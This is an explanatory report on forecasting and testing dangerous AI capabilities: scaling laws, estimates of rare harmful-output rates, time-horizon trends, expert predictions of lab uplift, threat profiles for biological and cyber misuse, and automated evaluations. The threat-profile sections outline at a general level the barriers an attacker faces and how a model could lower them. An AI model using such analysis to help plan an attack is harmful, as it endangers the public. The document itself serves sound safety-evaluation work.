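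The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They used copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of training, to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would start to beat chance. When they fitted the forecasts to all the copies, the predictions for four tests were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the better copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, forecasts succeeded with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared, and on the other two tests with about half.

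A fourfold lead is much shorter than the 1,000-fold lead in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, although that forecast left out the hardest problems. Forecasts based on hinting also spanned a factor of 1,000 on GSM8K, but they used different models and predicted the score rather than the point where it starts to rise.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, a set of programming problems called APPS, on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

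Fine-tuning a small model on a dangerous task also directly measures what a malicious user with access to the weights could get from that model, since the user could fine-tune it too. But the evaluator needs examples of the dangerous task, often a few hundred for each training run, and ends up with a model trained to do harm. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many different skills, as AI agents' tasks do.

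A developer can also watch for early signs inside a model while it trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes 30 small models of identical design that learned to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In each, a component that looks back at the previous token formed first, typically about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared. The time at which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability. In an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, this sign gave false alarms in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, although a stricter rule avoided them. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

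### Rare failures after release

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a finished model and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but no lower rate. At 0.3%, the model would fail 300,000 times in 100 million such requests. That is an upper limit, and the developer can't distinguish it from zero with this test. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million requests without a failure.

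A test is more informative if evaluators measure how close each request came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behavior. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include requests with even higher ones.

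To forecast those extremes, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction often follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n requests, the worst one should be about a one-in-n case, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score and then for the probability:

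ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a, and pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ))

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line gives the one-in-100 request an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 request 0.1%. Sampling one answer per request would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the line implies that the worst of 100,000 requests would succeed about 2% of the time, and the worst of 10 million about 11%.

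Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% when the researchers instead fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model that needs more protection.

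In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked whether a telltale word appeared. The average error on the worst request was only a factor of about 1.5, but repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

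Even if no single request is likely to succeed, many unlikely ones can add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer from n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Forecasts of this total from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They are too imprecise to predict the number of failures, but they can still show a developer that a model with no failures in testing will probably fail later.

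All these results depend on the test requests being a fair sample of what users will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, and note that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real users' messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050.

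Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the highest scores will keep following the straight line beyond the range of the test and that the test includes the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. If one request in 100 million belongs to a group that reliably defeats the model, a test of a million requests will probably include none from that group, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. Extrapolating from ordinary requests cannot reveal the group if the model's behavior on the two kinds of request is unrelated.

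Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its scores on a small sample predict its worst scores on a larger one, while discouraging it from becoming riskier. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training still has to include some of the rare requests, so it cannot prepare a developer for an attack that nobody has thought of.

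## Forecasting from released models, time trends and expert judgment

Scaling laws require a series of similar models, which outsiders rarely have, and they predict test scores rather than what people will do with a finished product. Forecasters can also learn from models already in use, the pace of past progress and the judgment of experts.

### Comparison with released models

In Practice 1.1 of its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting from proxy models, which are deployed models with capabilities similar to the planned model's. It advises developers to prefer proxies that many people use and researchers have studied, but also to consider models that are clearly weaker or stronger. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, developers should prioritize that risk when testing the new one.

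For each proxy, the developer collects evidence on how often people misuse it, how useful it is for harmful or dual-use tasks in the real world, and how well its safeguards work. A scaling law does not provide this evidence. The developer then estimates how much more capable the new model will be, given its design, budget and other resources.

This estimate is less certain if the two models are very different, if the effect of their differences is unclear, or if the tests of the proxy were unreliable or incomplete. The more uncertain the estimate, the more often the developer should test checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The developer can also let experts explore these checkpoints to look for kinds of misuse that nobody has listed.

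Once the model is finished, proxies also help developers interpret its test scores. If a proxy scored 60% on a hacking test but gave criminals little practical help, the same score is less alarming in a new model. The draft also recommends that developers compare their past risk predictions with what happened after the proxies' release, where that information exists.

Even a close match can depend on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises that test whether a model can work through an attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. A forecaster who chose a proxy from the narrow tasks alone would have overestimated GLM-5.2 on the longer ones. The proxy's misuse record might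 also be a poor guide to how people would misuse GLM-5.2, because they can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports overall capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

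The method is weakest for the most capable model of its day, because its developer can compare it only with weaker released models. Those models show which risks already exist, but the developer has to guess how much more the new model will be able to do. In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their cyber risk after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, a simulated network with no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

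The newest proxies also have the shortest track records. A model released two months ago may have few known cases of misuse because it poses little risk, or because investigators have not yet found the rest.

### Trends in task length

A forecaster with no suitable proxy can extend the trend in the best models' results over time. Ordinary test scores are awkward for this because they can't exceed 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs.

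To measure these lengths, METR paid people to attempt software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful people's times, then gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model it fitted a curve:

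P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log T)))

T is how long the task takes people, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter. GPT-2's 50% horizon was two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

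If the horizon doubles every d months, a forecast for t months ahead is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon. METR's original estimate of d was about seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, gives about 3.5 months for recent models.

Two groups have made similar estimates for hacking. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, using up to two million tokens, could solve about half of the tasks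 that take an expert roughly three hours.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original | Software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, recent models | Software | 3.5 months | 11 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

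Small differences in doubling time have large effects on the forecast date. Starting from three hours, the slower Lyptus trend reaches 40 hours, a working week, in about three years, and the faster one in 21 months. The choice of starting year for the trend therefore moves the date by more than a year.

Models released after METR published its original trend can be used to test it. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four of them, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. At a seven-month doubling time, their horizons were about 10% to 35% longer than forecast for their release dates. The errors were small, but all four models were ahead of the forecast, which suggested that the trend was speeding up. AISI's faster estimate for cyber tasks also soon proved too slow, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better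 than the trend. AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

The horizons are less certain than the doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months at the faster METR rate and eight months at the slower one. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

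Long tasks are also hard to time. METR's eight-hour limit excluded anyone who needed longer, and METR had to estimate the length of tasks that nobody completed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure.

Different tests can also show different trends over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems, followed a linear trend. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

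### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss so well that a sudden change in it seemed unlikely. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same collection of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training data.

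Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, but the new line fell by nearly 0.12.

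Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a four- to tenfold speed-up at the break, depending on how METR fitted the trend. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it did not correct for this, the early trend may look too flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions this problem and the small amount of test data, but doubts that the break is an artefact of measurement.

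A scaling law does not rule out such a break. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the law predicts that loss falls by less each year, so a sudden speed-up in the decline must come from much faster growth in compute or from better training methods. The published chart cannot separate these causes because it plots loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates.

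One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the delayed research and unused computing power all at once. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If it is right, the fast rate should not last. Averaged over the whole period, the two lines fitted to the 13 measurements show loss falling by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. Pachocki, however, thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, which would make loss fall even faster than the new rate.

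According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic used different data.

Two broad indices of capability, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in that skill could have raised test scores between GPT-4o and o3, while loss stayed flat. Kaplan (2026) also argues, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A forecaster who watched only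 OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 and might then have expected a larger jump in capability in 2026 than the indices show.

### Asking experts to predict a trial

Forecasters have no trend to extend when nobody has measured a quantity before, such as how much a chatbot helps a novice in a real laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site studied this in a randomized trial, in which novices attempted three core molecular biology tasks with or without language models. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

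Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

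The median forecast across all respondents was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet-only group and 22 points too high for the group with language models. The superforecasters' medians were off by about 2 and 11 points, respectively, and the virologists' by 23 and 35. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists' large errors came mainly from overestimating novices' ability rather than from expecting unusually large gains from AI. Their median forecasts of the success rate with and without language models differed by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. In relative terms, the virologists expected language models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Years of laboratory experience may make it harder to judge how difficult the work is for a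 beginner.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than it appears in the table. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of their resampled datasets. The trial's results are also noisy, because of the 153 participants, only about five in the group without language models and four in the group with them succeeded. The true success rate with language models could plausibly be as high as 13%. In that case, the superforecasters' 16% would be close, but the overall median of 27% would still be far too high.

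Survey respondents also estimated the probability that an accidental or deliberate human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median estimate of 0.18%.

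Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best predictors it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers also moved closer together, but only partly because of the new evidence, since the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

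Respondents also said how a different trial result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the barriers to an outbreak.

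Nobody can check these outbreak estimates in the same way as the trial predictions. An annual risk of 0.3% means one such outbreak in about 330 years on average, and 0.2% means one in 500, so a 2028 without an outbreak would be almost equally likely under both. Accurate predictions about the trial are some evidence of good judgment, but they don't show that the same people can estimate the risk of a rare disaster.

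### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | How its accuracy has been checked |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy models | A similar released model, with test results and records of misuse | Practice 1.1 gives no error rate; the draft asks developers to compare past predictions with actual impact |
| Time trends | Comparable results from models released over several years | Later models reached METR's predicted task lengths one to three months early, and some beat AISI's faster cyber trend |
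| Expert judgment | A precise question and informed respondents | In one trial, the median forecast for novices with language models was 22 points too high |

Time trends are the easiest forecasts to check, since every new model provides another test. They work best over a few months, when a change in the doubling time has little time to compound. A developer planning to release a model in two years would do better to consider several possible rates of progress, including one faster than any observed so far.

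Proxy comparisons use evidence about actual misuse, which trends in test scores leave out. They are most useful for a developer behind the frontier, whose new model will resemble models that people have already used for months. A developer at the frontier can use proxies to decide what to test, but needs trends, scaling laws or early checkpoints to estimate how much stronger its model will be.

Expert judgment can cover the steps between a test score and harm, but experts have erred in both directions. Parry and colleagues note that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI systems' near-term benchmark scores, but overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Adjusting every forecast upward would therefore improve the forecasts of scores but worsen the forecasts of help to novices. It is safer to ask experts separately how well a model will score and how much it will help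 a person. After seeing the 2025 results, their respondents predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

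## Turning a feared harm into tasks that can be tested

The forecasters who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial had a precise question to answer because the trial's designers had already chosen the participants (novices) and the tasks. Evaluators cannot test a fear as broad as "this model could help terrorists" until they turn it into a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, for which tasks, how, and what harm could result.

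### Building a threat profile

In its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to write threat profiles based on real data, case studies or expert opinion before they train a model. Each profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself.

For chemical and biological misuse, the institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor:

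- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise and few resources

Evaluators then fill in the details, such as the actor's laboratory experience, time, access to materials and skill with AI models.

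Broadly, an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon has to form a plan, obtain materials and a place to work, carry out the laboratory steps, correct mistakes and use the weapon. The institute sorts the obstacles into technical, operational and motivational barriers.

Technical barriers are gaps in scientific knowledge and hands-on skill. A model might explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. Operational barriers include money, time, equipment and suppliers who check their customers. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it may help someone plan with fewer resources. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult and the fear of being caught. A model could make the work look manageable or reduce the need for collaborators. Motivation is hard to score, though trials can record whether participants who use a model become more confident.

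The harm at the end of the chain can range from casualties in one crowded place to an epidemic. The institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly for models that may give malicious actors new chemical or biological capabilities. Other models can usually just be compared with a proxy model.

A detailed profile can be dangerous because it describes a route to harm. The institute suggests that developers publish their general categories of actor and consider sharing the details with only a limited group. Outsiders can then check whether a developer considered lone actors, but not whether it tested the steps where a lone actor would most likely fail.

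### Choosing which steps to test

The most informative steps to test are bottlenecks, where the actor would probably fail without help and a model could plausibly provide that help. If the actor can already complete a step with a search engine, even a perfect score by the model on that step is weak evidence of marginal risk.

The institute recommends choosing between scenarios by considering how severe the harm would be, how much a model would add to what the actor could do without it, and how likely models are to overcome the barriers in the period under review. For example, a professional laboratory may already be able to make a known pathogen, so a model would add little.

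Some developers use a narrower test. One company policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, this wording excludes models that make an already possible attack cheaper or more common.

Laboratory trials can help evaluators find bottlenecks. If most novices get stuck at the same step, evaluators can write an inexpensive automated test for it. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, 2025) instead derives its test questions from the technical and operational needs of biological attackers of varying ability.

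*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends tasks that match successive steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could help with the whole path. Its own three tasks leave some steps untested. Separate tests can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole path, because in a real attempt an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

### What passing and failing would show

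The dangerous task itself would be the most direct test, but it is often illegal, unethical or too risky to run. The institute distinguishes five relations between a test task and the misuse task:

| Test task | Example | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Direct evidence that it could help with misuse | Strong evidence that it could not yet do so |
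| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one | Strong evidence, if both tasks need the same skills | Strong evidence, if the proxy is no harder than the real task |
| Subtask | Helping a novice with one difficult laboratory step | One barrier is lower, but others may remain | It probably can't manage the whole chain |
| Similar skills | Solving puzzles from a hacking contest | A hint of danger, clearest in comparison with other models | Some reassurance, especially if released models do better |
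| Easier task | Finding flaws in short pieces of code | Very little | Good evidence that the harder task is out of reach |

All the failures in the table assume that the evaluators made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

Easier tasks are a cheap way to rule out danger when a model fails them, but models now fail them less often. In January 2025 the institute was already warning that leading models often matched human experts on such tasks in chemistry and biology. A model that passes needs a harder, more expensive test to determine whether it is dangerous.

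Hacking contests show why a task that only requires similar skills is weaker evidence than one that closely matches the feared harm. Their puzzles are small, and the organisers design them to be solvable and entertaining. Real software is much larger, and an attacker doesn't know in advance whether it contains a usable flaw. The institute therefore recommends these puzzles for comparing models with each other or with people, not for estimating directly what a model could do to real systems.

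A failed subtask can give false reassurance if the actor could have done that step without help. For example, a model might fail at planning an experiment but still help a trained biologist find out why one went wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) suggests giving the model hints that stand in for what the actor already knows. The score then measures how well the model does on the steps where the actor would need it. The same test could include many hints for a trained actor and none for a novice.

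### One cyber capability, two actors

Suppose a new model can find exploitable flaws in software. The institute treats criminal groups and states as separate threat profiles because they might use this capability very differently.

The criminal group wants ransom payments and can choose among thousands of victims, so it doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. Its main constraint is skilled labour. If each attempt cost $50 and one in 20 succeeded (invented numbers), a successful break-in would cost about $1,000, which could make it profitable to attack businesses too small to interest a skilled hacker. The institute calls this kind of gain "automation", which means more attacks with the same resources. It calls the gain "accessibility" if the model also lets people without hacking skills take part.

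A state that wants to spy on one foreign ministry would gain little from the same results. It already employs experts. The ministry's network is well defended and a failed attempt could alert the defenders, so a 5% success rate would be nearly useless. The state's bottleneck is more likely to be finding a flaw that the makers of hardened software don't know about. The institute calls this kind of progress "attainment" because it lets an actor use more sophisticated methods and succeed more often.

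To test the criminal profile, evaluators could have the model attack many ordinary systems in an isolated network, with a small budget and little expert guidance, and measure the cost of each success. To test the state profile, they could give experts the model and a large budget, have them attack a hardened, monitored system, and compare their results with those of similar experts working without the model.

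A model could pass the first test and fail the second, or do the reverse if it finds rare flaws only with expensive computing and constant expert guidance. A single score for "finding vulnerabilities" would hide this difference.

### Actor profiles for open-weight models

Developers often describe the actors they worry about in only a few words. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic described a cyberattacker fairly fully, as someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million for compute. Other companies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actors at all. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such descriptions.

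Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, facilities and equipment, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Some of the boundaries between levels draw on past attacks. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than about $50,000.

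Zhang aims the proposal mainly at open-weight models, whose developers can't restrict access after release and so have to anticipate every kind of user. An evaluator imagining a beginner might test the model only with prompts, while one imagining an expert would also fine-tune it.

Zhang recommends different tests for two invented actors, though an evaluator who labelled both "moderately capable" might use the same test for each. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and has been planning for months with less than $1,000. Because this person already knows the field, Zhang recommends testing help with planning rather than recall of facts, and using participants with doctoral training instead of undergraduates. The second is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI but know little about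 their targets and want quick results. For them, Zhang recommends testing over several sessions whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

The levels can still be misapplied. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, but assigns an AI skill level meant for people who run and control their own models. A person at that level could use an open-weight model without a hosted service's filters, so the choice of level would change the test. Zhang has also not tested whether the scheme makes evaluations more consistent.

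### Whose uplift matters

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers. Part of the dispute is whether evaluators should worry more about novice attackers or expert ones, who are far fewer but much closer to success.

The case for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. A country of 100 million people would have about 100 such people. If 50,000 people in the country have relevant training in biology, the expected number among them is only 0.05, or about a 1 in 20 chance of even one. For the two groups to add equally to the risk, a model would have to increase a trained person's chance of success by about 2,000 times as much as a novice's.

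Such a large difference is possible when a task has several barriers. Suppose it has five steps, and a novice has a 10% chance at each, while a trained person has a 90% chance at four of them and 10% at the fifth. A model raises the chance at that fifth step to 90% for everyone. The trained person's overall chance rises from about 7% to 59%, but the novice's rises only from 0.001% to 0.009%. The trained person's gain is over 6,000 times the novice's, enough to outweigh the larger number of novices. But if the model raises every step to 90%, everyone ends up at 59%, and almost all the added risk comes from novices.

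The dispute therefore depends largely on how many barriers a model removes. A model that helps with one or two steps is most dangerous when used by people who can already do the rest, so gains among experts can serve as an early warning, which a developer could miss by waiting until novices succeed. On computer-based tasks, novices have already made large gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that more people can now obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse, although physical work remains a separate barrier.

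The calculation also assumes that trained people are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause such harm. Too few attacks have occurred to check this, but some of the best-known attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the deadly 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a government biodefence researcher. But an expert who could already succeed alone gains little from a model.

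People between the two extremes may gain the most. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect organised groups to act on information more easily than lone actors because groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass many of the usual checks. States may gain less in relative terms, but even a small gain could matter when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities.

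Novices are easier to study than trained people, whose experience varies so much that it is hard to form comparable groups. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls gains among "super-experts" the most challenging case to measure. In November 2026 the developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning one biological attack scenario. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose novices and this scenario to convince the widest range of people, and warns that the result may not apply to other threats.

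Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each relevant type of user and level of expertise. They also recommend separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Separate results would show whether a model that gives novices little help still helps a graduate student past the one step that had stopped them.

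## Automated capability tests and the errors in their scores

After choosing tasks from a threat profile, evaluators usually start with tests that software can run and grade. The software gives a model tens or hundreds of tasks, records its answers or actions, and computes a score. Evaluators can repeat the test on every new model within days, which they can't do with trials that compare how people perform with and without a model. But a score can be well above or below the model's real ability, and some of these errors are larger than the differences between leading models.

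### How the tests run

The simplest automated test is a set of questions that the model answers without tools or worked examples. Reflection gave biology questions to its model Beam and twelve other open-weight models, allowing three attempts per question and up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Question sets cost little to run, but they test knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to carry out a project.

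Other tests let the model use tools. Anthropic runs one with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each. It has two hours to write and run code that predicts the scores of other sequences, and must also design new sequences that should score highly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, compares the results with those of 57 people who attempted the same task.

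In most cyber tests, the model works in a computer environment that evaluators try to isolate from the outside world. The model runs commands and uses the output to choose the next one, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its target may be a single program or a simulated company network. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, from a protected system.

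### How answers become scores

For multiple-choice questions, software compares the model's answer with a key. Some biology tests list several statements and ask the model to pick all the true ones. Reflection gives credit only for a perfect selection:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model chose. The bracket counts as 1 if the two sets match and 0 otherwise. Requiring an exact match makes guessing nearly useless, since ten statements allow 1,023 selections, but it also hides partial knowledge. If a model judged each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 59% of five-statement questions and 35% of ten-statement questions right.

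Free-form answers and plans need a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. A person or another model checks each answer or plan against the rubric. For some of its biology tests, Reflection used a jury of three models from different developers, which reduces the influence of any single model's mistakes.

Evaluators can often check success directly in a computer environment, because the model either retrieved the flag or didn't. Some tests also give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can attack known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, divides each attack into 16 steps that software can verify. Two models that both fail to complete an attack can therefore get different scores.

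### Ruling out danger cheaply

Evaluators start with inexpensive tests because a model's failure on an easier task can rule out danger. They move on to longer, more realistic tasks, and then to trials with people, only if the model does well.

Automated tests save money through reuse, since a good one can cost as much to create as a human trial. According to METR, two biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, while Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. METR adds that models now beat most biology tests within months, so developers can use each test fewer times before it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

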